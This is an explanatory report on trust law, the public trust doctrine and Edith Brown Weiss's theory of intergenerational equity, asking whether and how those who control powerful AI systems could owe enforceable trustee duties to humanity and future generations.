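# Trusteeship for humanity and future generations as a duty of those who control powerful AI

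## What is a trustee, and why apply the idea to people who do not yet exist?

A trustee holds property or power for someone else's benefit and answers for how they use it. Lawyers call this arrangement a trust. Most of its rules come from the English Court of Chancery, which spent centuries dealing with family money. For example, a man might leave his estate to a child too young to manage it and ask a friend to look after it until the child grew up. Courts in England, the United States and other countries with English-derived law still apply much the same rules to family funds and charities.

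Lawyers and philosophers have since stretched the idea well beyond family money. Some writers treat the Earth as something each generation holds in trust for later ones. Courts in several countries treat certain natural resources, such as lakebeds and shorelines, as property that governments hold in trust for the public. Some legal theorists go further and argue that a state's authority over its people is itself a trustee's power. The newest candidates are the companies and governments that control the most capable AI systems; OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has declared that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. (Fiduciary is the wider word for anyone who must use discretionary power in another's interest. Trustees, company directors and guardians are all fiduciaries.)

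The idea of a trustee extends to people who do not yet exist because they cannot hold power to account in the usual ways. Companies treat customers decently in part because customers can leave, governments worry about voters, and careless drivers can be sued. People alive in 2150 cannot vote or sue today, and they have nothing to offer or withhold. If duties came only from bargains, nobody today would owe them anything, and a town council would do no wrong by burying poison under a school, as long as the drums held for sixty years.

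Many living people are not much better placed than future people. Suppose an AI company's system upends the market for everything a farmer grows, in a country where the company sells nothing. He is not its customer, employee or shareholder, and he has no vote where it has its headquarters. Unlike future people, he is alive now and his government might take up his case, but he himself has almost no leverage over the company.

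English law has long provided for people who cannot press their own claims. The Crown is *parens patriae*, which Casey (2025), in *The Attorney's Bridle*, translates as father of the people, and it has a special responsibility for those who "cannot vindicate their own entitlements". A private trust does something similar for particular beneficiaries, who need not have paid for it, agreed to it or even heard of it. Because the duty comes from the trustee's position, trusteeship could apply where a contract cannot.

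### How a trust works

Suppose a woman puts 1,000,000 into a fund. Her son will receive payments from it during his life, and any children who survive him will receive the capital when he dies. She is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and sets its terms. The bank or friend who holds the money is the trustee, and the fund is the trust property. The son and his future children are beneficiaries, even though he has no children yet.

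The Illinois General Assembly's *Requirements for creation* requires a settlor who has the capacity to create a trust and intends to do so, a definite beneficiary (with exceptions, mainly for charitable trusts), and a trustee with duties to perform. The same person cannot be both sole trustee and sole beneficiary, since someone who owes duties only to themselves can waive them at any time.

A trust can have a beneficiary who has not been born. In Illinois, a beneficiary counts as definite if anyone can ascertain who it is "now or in the future". The official comment in the Colorado Bar Association's *Uniform Trust Code*, a 2005 report on a model law for American states, allows for beneficiaries who are unborn or not yet identifiable, and courts can appoint someone to represent them. So trust lawyers have long been used to the odd idea of owing a duty to a person who does not yet exist.

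The Illinois rule is subject to any applicable rule against perpetuities, which limits how long people can tie up property after they die. In its classic form, the rule requires a beneficiary's interest to become certain, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. Many places have loosened the rule, and some have dropped it. Where it still applies, the grandmother can provide for her grandchildren, but she cannot make a private trust for whoever is living in 2400. Anyone who wants to apply trust law to distant generations has to draw on the law of charities, which can last indefinitely.

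### The trustee's duties

A trustee's first duty is loyalty. California's *Probate Code section 16002*, as published by Public.Law, requires a trustee to administer the trust "solely in the interest of the beneficiaries", which means he may not act even partly for himself.

Two stricter rules protect this duty. The first forbids conflicts of interest. A trustee who wants to buy the trust's house would like a low price, but he should seek a high one for the beneficiary. California's code, in the 2010 edition on Justia, bars him from any transaction in which he has an interest adverse to the beneficiary. He breaks the rule by putting himself in that position, even if he never favours his own interest. The second rule forbids unauthorised profit. LawTeacher, a legal education site, quotes Lord Herschell's statement of both rules in *Bray v Ford* (1896), where he called the ban on profit "an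 inflexible rule", though one that the terms of the trust can relax.

*Keech v Sandford* (1726) made the profit rule famous. According to judy.legal's short report, *Keech v. Sanford*, a trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, and the landlord refused. A landlord of ordinary land could seize goods on the premises if the rent went unpaid, but this landlord would have had nothing to seize. He would have had to rely on the tenant's promise to pay, and a child could not make a binding one. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

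The trustee does not seem to have harmed the child. There was clear proof that the landlord would never have renewed the lease for the child, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord King, did not find fraud. King still ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits made since the renewal, while protecting him from liability under the lease's terms. King conceded that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. But he reasoned that if a trustee could keep a lease whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary, very few leases would ever be renewed for beneficiaries.

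The child lost the renewal because she could not bargain, and the court protected her anyway. *The Remedial Principle of Keech v. Sandford Reconsidered* (Hicks, 2010) cites pleadings which suggest that the child was a girl. They also mention a payment that may or may not have had an innocent explanation. King probably never looked into it, since the answer would not have changed his decision. Lord Eldon, a later Lord Chancellor, reckoned that courts fail to detect actual wrongdoing by fiduciaries in "ninety-nine cases out of a hundred". If he was even roughly right, a rule that requires proof of bad motives protects almost nobody, least of all a beneficiary who cannot watch the trustee.

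English judges had the chance to soften the rule three centuries later and declined it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), three men who owed fiduciary duties to the businesses they worked for had diverted a business opportunity and exploited it for themselves. They asked the court to let fiduciaries keep any profit that they could have made without a breach. All seven justices said no. The sums were not small: Blackstone Chambers (2025), a set of London barristers, put the profits at around $170 million, less a 25% allowance for the men's work, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) gave the amount to be handed over as $134 million. (Three quarters of 170 is 127.5, so at least one of these figures is loose.)

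The justices differed on why. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, held that the rule exists to deter fiduciaries from temptation, and that the duty to hand over profits is part of being a fiduciary and applies without a demand from the principal or a court order. Lord Leggatt disagreed. He thought handing over profits is a remedy for a breach like any other. Briggs's view is more attractive for beneficiaries who cannot make demands, because it puts the trustee under the duty before anyone has noticed the profit. In practice, somebody still has to bring the case, and the claimants in *Rukhadze* were businesses able to fight through three levels of court.

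A loyal trustee can still make foolish decisions, so the law adds a duty of prudence, or care. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) describes it as making decisions in the beneficiary's interests with reasonable diligence and prudence. A trustee who puts the whole fund into a cousin's restaurant has probably breached this duty, even if he honestly believes the restaurant will succeed. The duty is less precise than the ban on profit because what counts as reasonable varies with the circumstances, and a court usually has to ask what a careful person would have done in the trustee's place.

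Californian law also requires a trustee with two or more beneficiaries to deal impartially with them when investing and managing the trust property, "taking into account any differing interests" (FindLaw, *California Code, Probate Code*). The settlor can change this duty. The California Law Revision Commission, which advises the state on its statutes, notes that a trust's terms may let the trustee favour one beneficiary over the others.

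Finally, the trustee must account to the beneficiary by keeping records, reporting, and showing what has become of the property. The contents page in Public.Law's *Duties of Trustees* lists a whole article of California's code on this duty. The other duties depend on it. Boine cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's view that one mark of a fiduciary relationship is that monitoring the fiduciary is too burdensome for the other side. Reporting shifts that burden to the fiduciary, who already has the information.

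### One fund, two generations

Numbers make impartiality between the living and the unborn easier to understand. The grandmother's fund of 1,000,000 earns 6% a year, while prices rise by 2%. We leave aside tax and fees, and assume her terms let the trustee decide how much of the return to pay out.

The trustee could send the son the full 60,000 every year, and the balance would still be 1,000,000 after ten years. But with 2% annual inflation, prices would rise over that time by a factor of 1.02 to the power of ten, or about 1.219, so the 1,000,000 would buy only what roughly 820,000 bought at the start. The grandchildren's capital would have lost 18% of its buying power even if no investment had done badly.

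Alternatively, the trustee pays out 40,000 in the first year and leaves 20,000 in the fund, which grows to 1,020,000, in step with prices. In the second year the fund earns 61,200, and the trustee pays out 40,800 and leaves 20,400 in the fund, and so on.

| | Pay out everything | Keep enough to match inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid to the son, year 1 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Paid to the son, year 10 | 60,000 | about 47,800 |
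| Total paid over ten years | 600,000 | about 438,000 |
| Fund after ten years | 1,000,000 | about 1,219,000 |
| Fund in first-year prices | about 820,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the first policy the son is 162,000 better off over the decade and the fund ends up 219,000 smaller. The amounts differ because money left in the fund keeps earning 6%.

The trustee has an incentive to favor the son. If the son's payment drops from 60,000 to 40,000, he will want to know why, and he may hire a lawyer. The grandchildren do not exist yet, and when they do, they will see a fund with 1,000,000 in it and may never wonder whether it should hold more. A trustee who wants to avoid complaints will therefore pay out the full 60,000. This involves no fraud and hardly any selfishness, only a tendency to give more weight to people who can complain.

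Impartiality does not automatically require the 40,000. Due regard for both sides need not mean equal treatment, and if the son were seriously ill, the trustee might have good reason to pay him more. If the grandmother had written that her son must receive all the income, the trustee would have to pay it, and impartiality would mainly affect the choice of investments, since a portfolio that pays out less and grows more would favour the grandchildren. The duty therefore forbids ignoring the grandchildren but leaves a wide range of defensible choices. Within that range, a court looks to what the settlor wrote. Nobody has written such a document on behalf of humanity, which will be a difficulty for every attempt to extend trusteeship that far.

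### Who gets to complain?

When Ann Cracherode died in 1802, her will left the rest of her fortune, some £30,000, in trust to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. Her cousins sued. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, Sir William Grant held in 1804 that the trust was void, and Lord Eldon agreed on appeal in 1805. The bishop could neither keep the money nor give it to good causes, so it went to the next of kin.

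Grant's reasoning is the source of the beneficiary principle, which says that every non-charitable trust needs a definite object, somebody in whose favour a court can order the trustee to perform. Without such a person, no court could control what the bishop did, and "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust". Eldon explained that a court must be able to review how the trustee runs the trust, correct him if he runs it badly, and carry out the trust itself if he dies. A court could do none of these with "benevolence and liberality", because almost any generous act would satisfy the words.

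Later judges relaxed the principle somewhat. Since the House of Lords decided *McPhail v Doulton*, a trustee may choose among a large class of people as long as one can tell whether any given person belongs to it. But Lord Wilberforce, who gave the leading speech, added that some classes are hopelessly wide, citing all the residents of Greater London as an example. The human race, present and future, is a much wider class.

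Charitable trusts avoid this problem. If the will had limited the bishop to charitable purposes, however general, the gift would have been valid. It failed because benevolence covers more than charity does. English courts had already built up a list of charitable purposes by analogy with those in a statute of 1601, so they could tell whether a trustee had strayed from them. The attorney general, the government's chief law officer, could bring the complaint. A charitable trust exists for the community at large, and under the Uniform Trust Code the people who receive its money are not legally its beneficiaries, and the attorney general acts in their place.

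The attorney general inherits this role from the Crown's position as parent of the people. Lord Eldon held that where someone gives money to charity without naming any trustee or object, the King is the "constitutional trustee". *The Attorney General's Role in Relation to Charities*, from Jersey, uses that phrase in tracing the role to feudal times. In an answer to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1999), the Solicitor General said that the attorney general is responsible for starting proceedings to protect a charity, and for taking part in any case where the trustees' interests and the charity's purposes diverge. One attorney general claims, in a document published by UK Parliament, to do this work independently of any other body or person.

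The attorney general has a general duty to protect the beneficiaries of charitable trusts, but has discretion over whether to act in a particular case. In Hansard (1989), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, described the duty as defending the beneficiaries' interests and asserting them when necessary. Lord Denning, a retired judge, then asked whether the attorney general should go to court over the wording of a particular trust deed, since its beneficiaries had no means or capacity to do so. Lord Mackay replied in Hansard (1990) that if someone drew the matter to the attorney general's attention, he "will consider whether or not" to bring proceedings. Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, similarly said in *Stanway v Attorney-General* (2000) that the attorney general tells the court where the public interest lies "as he sees it". Charity law solves the problem of having no one to complain by giving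 the job to one official, so the beneficiaries depend on that official's judgement, budget and courage.

### AI holders, and three tests

In this report, an AI holder is a person, company or state that controls one of the most capable AI systems. Control means the power to decide how the system is trained, who may use it and for what, and whether it runs. Someone who only uses the system is not an AI holder, and neither is the system itself.

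This definition of a trustee is narrower than some in the field, but the duty discussed here is owed to more people. In her working draft, Boine proposes that companies deploying AI owe loyalty chiefly to the people who use their systems and the people the systems are used on. A chatbot's user can be identified and can stop using it. It is harder to defend the claim that an AI holder owes something to everyone, including a farmer who has no account and the people who will be alive in 2150.

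If the holder of a powerful AI were a trustee, humanity would be the beneficiary and control over the system would be the trust property, but there would be no settlor, the person who places property in trust. In Frankel's account of fiduciaries, which Boine adopts, someone entrusts them with property or power. A company that built its system with its investors' money can fairly object that humanity never entrusted it with anything. Power over other people may be enough to create the duty without entrustment, but that requires an argument that private trust law does not supply.

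Even a sound argument for the duty would leave open whether anyone could enforce it. A duty has enforceable content when it passes three tests:

- Breach: the duty is specific enough that the trustee could break it and an outsider could tell.
- Complainant: someone has standing, the legal right to bring that complaint before a court or similar body.
- Remedy: some body is able to do something about it, such as reverse the act, take away the profit or replace the trustee.

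*Keech* passes all of these tests. A court could establish whether the trustee had taken the lease, the complaint reached Chancery even though the beneficiary was a child, and the Lord Chancellor could transfer the lease from the trustee to the child. The bishop's gift fails the test of breach. It also fails the test of a complainant, because there was no one in whose favour a court could order performance. A charitable trust passes, but its complainant is the attorney general, so enforcement depends on the attorney general's willingness to act.

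A duty can pass one of the tests of standing, breach and remedy but fail another. If an AI holder publicly promised to publish a safety report every March, anyone could check in April whether it had done so, but a stranger who had read the promise could not normally sue over it. If the stranger could sue, but the promise were to benefit all humanity, breach would be hard to prove because almost any product launch could count as keeping it. Even if the promise were precise and the complainant had every right to sue, the AI holder could break it by releasing the system's files for anyone to copy. A court could still award damages, but it could not get the copies back.

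## What does the planetary trust require of each generation?

Edith Brown Weiss, a professor of international law at Georgetown University, did more than anyone to turn the trust into a theory about generations. In *The Planetary Trust* (1984), she argued that the human species holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all of its generations. She thought trust law, which has long been used to settle disputes between heirs, could help work out what those generations owe one another. She expanded the argument into a book, *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). Lawyers usually call the underlying principle intergenerational equity, which means fairness between generations.

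In her theory, each generation is both a trustee for later generations and a beneficiary of what earlier ones left, so it may use the Earth but must also look after it. This is a little like making a son the trustee of his mother's fund, where he may pay himself an income but must save the capital for children he does not yet have. A family lawyer would want an outsider to check the accounts, but everyone who could check how the living generation uses the Earth belongs to that generation.

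Weiss's main argument for equality between generations borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society. In *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, a chapter published by the United Nations University, Weiss imagines a generation that does not know when in history it will live. It would not agree to let the first generations use everything up, because it might come last. It would want to find the Earth in at least as good a condition as any earlier generation did, and to have as good access to it. It also would not want a rule against changing anything, which Weiss thinks would suit only a subsistence economy.

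### Options, quality and access

One of the three duties Weiss derives from this argument is to conserve options. It forbids a generation from narrowing the range of natural and cultural resources so far that later people have fewer ways to solve their own problems. In one of her examples, a country plants a few high-yield crops and lets the wild varieties die out. Its people may eat well for decades, but when the climate changes, their descendants will have little to breed from. She also objects to discarding the cultural resources of all but a few dominant cultures. The duty still allows development. Covering a field with solar panels prevents farming there for a while, but it may save fuels that later people will need. If a dam would destroy a unique natural resource, she wants people to proceed "extremely cautiously, if at all".

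The duty to conserve quality requires each generation to pass on the environment in no worse condition than it received it. It forbids using air, water and soil as free dumps and leaving the costs to later generations. Weiss explains the difference between quality and options with a trust that owns shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee swaps them for shares in worse companies in the same industries, the holdings fall in quality but remain as varied as before. If he puts everything into one oil company, the holdings may keep their value but lose their variety.

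The duty to conserve access requires each generation to give its own members fair access to what earlier generations left, and to preserve that access for later ones. It forbids both discrimination and leaving people so poor that their access is only nominal. In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008), a reprint of a paper from the 1980s, Weiss gives climate change as an example. She says poor countries whose climates get worse will bear the heaviest burden because they have the least capacity to adapt, so she calls for measures to help countries adapt. Barresi's summary of the book in *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations* (1997) explains that richer countries must help pay for poorer ones to meet their duties to the future.

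Weiss also lists acts that probably infringe the rights of later generations. Some are familiar environmental harms, such as producing waste that nobody can confidently contain, or damaging soil so badly that nothing can live in it. Others concern culture and knowledge, such as destroying libraries and gene banks set up for later generations, or essential knowledge like how long nuclear waste takes to decay. To decide whether other acts belong on the list, she would ask whether the effects spread widely or last long, whether anyone could reverse them at an acceptable cost, and whether many people would consider them significant.

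In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust* (2024), published forty years after the first article, Weiss proposes six strategies for carrying out the trust: a declaration committing states to the future, representation for future generations, scientific research, monitoring, new institutions, and education. Her most concrete proposal, under monitoring, is for "intergenerational assessments." Governments already assess the environmental impact of large projects, but they often neglect the long term. The new assessments would also cover other fields and apply to private bodies. She wants companies and banks to consider long-term effects in their decisions at every level.

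Weiss also wants the trust to cover new dangers explicitly, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology, cyber technology and artificial intelligence. She had already listed AI as a threat in an earlier version of the article, published in 2020. She did not work out what the principles of options, quality and access would require of an AI company.

### Nobody signed the deed

Jeffrey Gaba, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, thinks the comparison with a trust is a mistake. In *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust* (2003), he points out that the Earth has no obvious settlor, and so no terms to tell a trustee what to do. Gaba accepts that people have moral obligations to the future, but argues that having an obligation doesn't make someone a trustee. He gives the example of his dog, to which he believes he has obligations even though he doesn't hold his assets in trust for it.

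Weiss answered in 1984 that each generation makes an "implied declaration" that it holds the planet's resources in trust for later ones, an intention she found in cultures and religions around the world. This is doubtful as history, since many generations have acted as if they had no such intention. Gaba raises a further objection that is hard to answer. If the duty comes from an agreement or from God, that source already justifies the duty, and calling the result a trust adds nothing. At worst the argument is circular, because the trust creates the rights of future people and those rights give the trust its purpose.

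Gaba seems right that the trust is not the source of the duty. But Weiss has a better argument, which imagines a generation that does not know when it will live and does not depend on a settlor. In that argument, the duties rest on equality between generations, and the trust is a way of organising them. Weiss never claimed that every rule of trust law would carry over, and Gaba quotes her warning against importing "the minutiae of American trust law".

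The lack of a deed causes more trouble in practice. Trust law gives a trustee wide discretion where no deed sets the terms, and Gaba shows how little this would protect future people. A trustee can generally sell one asset and buy another. He normally has to make the property productive, so leaving an oilfield untouched could be a breach. He can take reasonable pay for his work. The living are beneficiaries as well as trustees, so they can also take a share, provided they show due regard for the other beneficiaries. A generation that pumped all its oil, spent some of the money on itself and invested the rest could plausibly claim to have followed all of these rules. Trust law therefore does not supply the three duties, so Weiss had to write them herself. She argues that any generation would have agreed to them if it didn't know its place in time.

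### No worse than what?

"No worse condition" needs a baseline, and Weiss uses two. Suppose that each of five generations lets a stock of fish shrink by a tenth, so that the fifth passes on about 59% of the original stock (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If the sixth generation keeps the stock steady, it meets the first baseline, because it passes on what it received. But Weiss also says that a generation would want the Earth in as good a condition as any earlier generation had it, and by that standard the stock it passes on is about 41% too small.

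Weiss argues that a generation which inherits damage must repair it, even at considerable cost, although it may borrow to spread the cost over several generations. This keeps the baseline from falling each time a generation fails in its duty. It also makes people repair damage that earlier generations caused, and it is not obvious how far back this duty should reach. Much of Europe was once forest, and few people think the living must replant all of it. Weiss also thinks that a generation must pass on more diversity and higher quality if there will be more people to share them.

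Weiss thinks a generation may sometimes replace what it uses up with something else. It could use up more of a mineral and cause modest pollution if it also passed on enough income, capital and knowledge for later people to find substitutes and clean up. But over long periods, compound interest can make almost any destruction seem like a good deal for later generations. Suppose a generation fells a forest, sells the timber for 100 million and invests the money at 2% above inflation. A century later, its descendants have about 724 million in today's prices, but no forest. They are much better off if they only wanted timber, but the money can't replace a plant whose last specimens grew in that forest.

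Gaba argues that exploiting resources trades one set of options for another, so a permanent loss does not necessarily break the duty to conserve options. He also quotes fellow legal scholars Daniel Farber and Paul Hemmersbaugh, who doubt that the living must preserve everything, since very rich parents are not necessarily irresponsible if they leave their children only moderately rich.

Weiss concedes that people would need a framework for making these trade-offs, including measures of diversity and quality, baselines, and better forecasts of technology. Without one, an outsider can rarely tell whether a generation has kept the duty of quality, so the duty does badly on the test of breach. Weiss's theory is most precise when it forbids destroying something unique, where a breach is much easier to judge. If a government burns the only copy of an archive, no one needs an index to see that later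 people have lost it, and no amount of money in a fund will bring it back.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Anthony D'Amato, an American international lawyer, questioned whether future people could complain. He relied on what the philosopher Derek Parfit had called the non-identity problem. If a government banned coal to protect the people of 2150, the ban would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After enough generations, the population would be entirely different. D'Amato drew on chaos theory to argue that even small policies have this effect.

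Suppose the government does not ban coal, and a woman born in 2150 has to live with floods and dangerous heat. Her life is still worth living, and she cannot say a ban would have made it better, because with a ban she would never have been born. D'Amato concluded in *Do we owe a Duty to Future Generations* (1990) that benefit to future people cannot by itself morally justify a policy, because the policy prevents those very people from existing. According to Weiss, he wanted to base environmental duties on a moral relationship with nature itself instead.

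In *Future generations* (1982), Parfit drew a different lesson from the same problem: an act can be wrong even if it makes no specific individual worse off. This seems the more sensible conclusion. If a council buried poison under a school, it would be a poor excuse that the burial also changed which children were in the classrooms.

Weiss answered D'Amato in *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment* (1990) by arguing that a generation holds its rights as a group, whatever the number and identity of its members. On her view, people can check whether the living have respected those rights by examining the condition of the planet, without knowing who will be born. D'Amato was not persuaded and asked whether a group would still be the same group if somebody wiped out all its members and replaced them with other people.

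Family trusts suggest a simpler reply. In the earlier example, the capital goes to any children who survive the son. Suppose the trustee wrongly pays the son too much, and the extra money leads him to marry sooner and have different children from the ones he would otherwise have had. Those children owe their existence to the breach, but a court would be unlikely to tell them that they have therefore lost nothing. Because they fit the description in the deed, the court would compare what they received with what the deed entitled them to, not with how they would have fared without the breach.

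"Whoever is alive in 2150" could have a claim in the same way, without anyone having to decide whether a group survives the replacement of all its members. But this reply depends on an entitlement fixed in advance. No deed establishes one for the Earth, so it has to come from Weiss's argument that generations are equals. Anyone who rejects that argument will not be persuaded by the comparison with a family trust.

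Weiss grants that people could speak only of obligations to future generations, not of rights. She objects that the living would then define their obligations to suit themselves.

### What governments have accepted

Governments have mostly preferred to accept obligations to future generations without recognizing that those generations have rights. In 1997 UNESCO's member states adopted a declaration on the responsibilities of present generations, and Weiss noted that it covered obligations but not rights.

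The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and gives legal advice to UN bodies, has been cautious too. In 1995 it declined to hear New Zealand's challenge to French nuclear tests. Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that the court must regard itself as a trustee of future generations' rights, much as a national court protects an infant. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the court itself mentioned "generations unborn". In her reply to Barresi (1997), Weiss wrote that this arguably recognized their interests implicitly.

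That recognition did not become a general rule. Jane Anstee-Wedderburn wrote in *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* (2014) that international law still did not recognise intergenerational equity as a binding principle. Ten years later, Weiss was still calling on states to affirm it. In his doctoral study, *The Legal Relationship between Present and Future Generations* (2022), Bustami concludes that states are the primary bearers of the duty and describes future generations as potential rights holders.

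Heads of state and government adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) at the Summit of the Future that September. In the zero draft, from March, the leaders recalled that they had "repeatedly reaffirmed our obligations to future generations". In the adopted preamble, they reaffirmed "our pledge to future generations" and, separately, their respective obligations under international law. The new wording apparently reflects a distinction between a pledge and an obligation. The declaration is not a treaty, and it gives no one a right to sue.

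The International Court of Justice went further in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, finding that states have binding duties to prevent foreseeable climate harm and to exercise stringent due diligence. The General Assembly had asked about the legal consequences for states that cause significant climate harm, including harm to "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations". Winzer and Adolph (2025) write in *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* that due diligence includes regulating private actors. Journalists Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) reported that, in the court's view, those harmed may be entitled to reparations.

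This gives future people some legal protection, but not a claim of their own. An advisory opinion is not binding by itself, and only states can be parties to a case before the court. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *A landmark climate verdict*, explains that the court treated these obligations as *erga omnes*, or owed to the international community as a whole. A state can therefore complain of a breach without having suffered special harm, but it still needs a court with jurisdiction over the state it accuses. The woman born in 2150 depends on a government taking up her cause today, much as the beneficiaries of a charity depend on the attorney general. National courts have sometimes been more generous, partly through the public trust doctrine.

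The opinion is about greenhouse gases, so it does not create duties for those who control AI. But it shows how a duty to future generations can affect a private company. The state owes the duty and must regulate the company to fulfill it.

### Can anyone hold an AI system in trust?

Weiss lists AI as a threat to what humanity holds in trust. The claim that an AI system is itself trust property is much bolder.

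If AI is a threat, it hardly matters who owns it. A chemical company that owns its factory still may not empty its tanks into the river. Likewise, if a company's AI system helped someone release a pathogen that wiped out a staple crop, the company could not defend itself by saying it had paid for the system. The planetary trust can therefore limit what AI holders do to the Earth and its cultures without any argument over who made the models.

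The bolder claim starts with the models' training data. Weiss's trust covers cultural resources, and developers train their models on an enormous stock of writing, pictures and computer code, much of it inherited from people now dead. An AI holder who says "we built this" leaves out that large contribution. But the holder is partly right. Nobody can refuse to share the Earth on the ground that they made it, but AI systems would not exist without the engineers who designed the models and the investors who paid for the chips and electricity.

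John Locke gave the best-known defence of this kind of ownership in the seventeenth century. He argued that people who mix their labour with something held in common make it their own, on a condition that Barresi quotes: "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". Training seems to meet this condition, because a model can learn from every book in a library and the books remain available to everyone else. Living authors may have a good complaint about payment, but it is theirs rather than humanity's. A company would fail the condition if it bought the only copy of an archive and shut everyone else out. Locke's argument therefore gives the AI holder a decent claim to the model but no claim to the knowledge it learned from.

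Weiss would reply that owners have duties too. She points to German law, where private property carries social obligations and legislatures can restrict its use for the public good, sometimes without compensation. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ownership settles the question. But these obligations do not make the owner a trustee, and the restrictions depend on a legislature being willing to act.

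The duty of access is the hardest to apply to AI because AI is a product, not an inherited planet. The duty protects each generation's access to the legacy of earlier ones, and a company's newly built model is not part of that legacy. Weiss does protect some things that the living have made, but her examples, such as libraries and gene banks, are endowments meant for future generations, and a commercial chatbot is not. The duty still covers inherited knowledge, so an AI holder could charge for its model but could not deny others access to the archive it was trained on.

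The duty of quality has a similar difficulty, since no earlier generation handed the model down and there is no original condition to preserve. The duty can still apply to the model's effects on the world. But the AI holder can easily reply that whatever the system damages, it will also produce new medicines, wealth and knowledge, and Weiss allows gains of that kind to count against losses. That reply may be true, but nobody has the measures needed to check it.

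The duty to conserve options holds up best, because later people lose just as much when the person who took a choice away owned the tool. If an AI holder put its system in charge of a country's army in a way that no later government could undo, this would meet all of Weiss's criteria, since the effects would be widespread, irreversible and significant to a great many people. Options could also be lost less visibly. If most of the world came to rely on two or three models trained mainly in a few dominant languages, humanity would be taking the same risk with its culture that the careless trustee took when he put everything into one oil company.

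Even this duty applies only "on balance", so an AI holder could argue that its system opens up more options than it closes. That argument is weakest when the holder is about to do something irreversible, but a guardian for future generations who sued after such an act might win the case and still be unable to give them back their choice. The intergenerational assessments that Weiss proposes would come early enough, but they would only provide a warning, and somebody would also need the power to stop the project.

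Weiss also places these duties on whole generations, with states as guarantors, but an AI company is neither a generation nor a state. Her approach is reasonable for most environmental harm, because no single coal plant determines the climate of 2150. But a company that controls a powerful enough AI system might be able to close off options for everyone on its own. That power over other people would be a good reason to place the duty on the company directly, but the planetary trust does not explain why power should make anyone a trustee.

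## When have courts enforced a public trust for future generations?

The public trust doctrine is the rule that a government holds certain resources in trust for the public and may not freely give them away. Unlike the planetary trust, courts have applied it in many lawsuits. American judges took it from English law, under which the Crown owned the land beneath tidal waters but could not use its title to keep the public from fishing and sailing there. After independence, each state took over the Crown's title, subject to the same public rights. For decades the doctrine mattered mainly in disputes over oyster beds and wharves.

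### The harbour Illinois gave away

In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad the bed of Lake Michigan along Chicago's waterfront, out to a mile from shore. The grant covered more than 1,000 acres, including most of the city's harbour. A later legislature repealed it in 1873. In 1883 the state's attorney general sued, in the words of Justice Stephen Field, "in the name of its people". According to Lexplug's *Illinois Central Railroad Co. v. Illinois*, a lower federal court held that the repeal was valid.

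The railway had a good argument that Illinois had to honour its sale. In *Fletcher v Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court had refused to let Georgia take back land that its legislators had sold in return for bribes, because the federal Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Illinois's sale was lawful, so the case for enforcing it seemed even stronger.

In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Illinois, four to three. Justice Field answered that the state had never owned the lakebed in the way Georgia owned its land. Illinois could dispose of parcels when this caused no "substantial impairment of the interest of the public in the waters", so it could let someone build a wharf but not hand over the harbour of a great city. Field compared the trust to the police power, a state's general authority to keep order and protect health and safety, and wrote that a state could abdicate neither.

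The railway lost the lakebed but kept its tracks and the piers it had already built in shallow water. In 1990 a federal judge relied on the decision to stop Loyola University in Chicago from filling in 18.5 acres of the lake for its campus, even though the legislature had approved the plan.

In *Illinois Central*, the state of Illinois, which was the trustee, sued because it had changed its mind about a deal and wanted its property back. The case would have been little help to a resident of Chicago if the legislature had been content with the deal.

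### Citizens bring the complaint

In his 1970 article *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law*, Joseph Sax, then a law professor at the University of Michigan, asked why public agencies kept giving up parks and shorelines that most people wanted to keep. He thought the cause was political, since a developer who stands to make millions will follow a planning decision for years, while most of a million residents who each lose a little won't hear about it. Sax thought citizens could sue under the doctrine, and courts could correct for this imbalance by requiring clear legislative approval and a public justification before an agency gave up trust land. He also drafted a Michigan statute, passed the same year, that lets anyone sue to protect natural resources.

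Sax was mainly worried about a poorly organised majority of living people. His argument applies more strongly to people who do not exist yet, since they cannot organise at all.

The best-known test of Sax's idea came at Mono Lake, a salt lake east of the Sierra Nevada. According to Quimbee's study aid *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court*, Los Angeles got a permit in 1940 to divert four of the five streams that feed the lake, and the water fell until a third of the lake's surface had dried out and one of its two islands had become a peninsula. Predators could then walk to the birds' nests, and the birds left. According to *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*, a Berkeley student named Tim Such, who had read Sax, first suggested using the doctrine in court. The National Audubon Society and the Mono Lake Committee sued the city in 1979.

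In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court*, Justice Allen Broussard (1983) held for California's highest court that nobody can acquire a permanent right to take water in a way that harms the public trust. The state must keep supervising the water after it grants a permit. Los Angeles had relied on a valid permit for almost forty years, but according to ELR's *National Audubon Soc'y v. Superior Court of Alpine County*, the state water board had "both the power and the duty" to reconsider the city's diversions.

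The court did not order Los Angeles to stop taking water. It accepted that the state might sometimes have to let a city harm a lake, and asked only that the state protect trust uses "whenever feasible". It took another eleven years to work out what that meant for Mono Lake. In that time, other lawsuits won water for trout in the streams, and the legislature created a fund that favoured protecting the basin.

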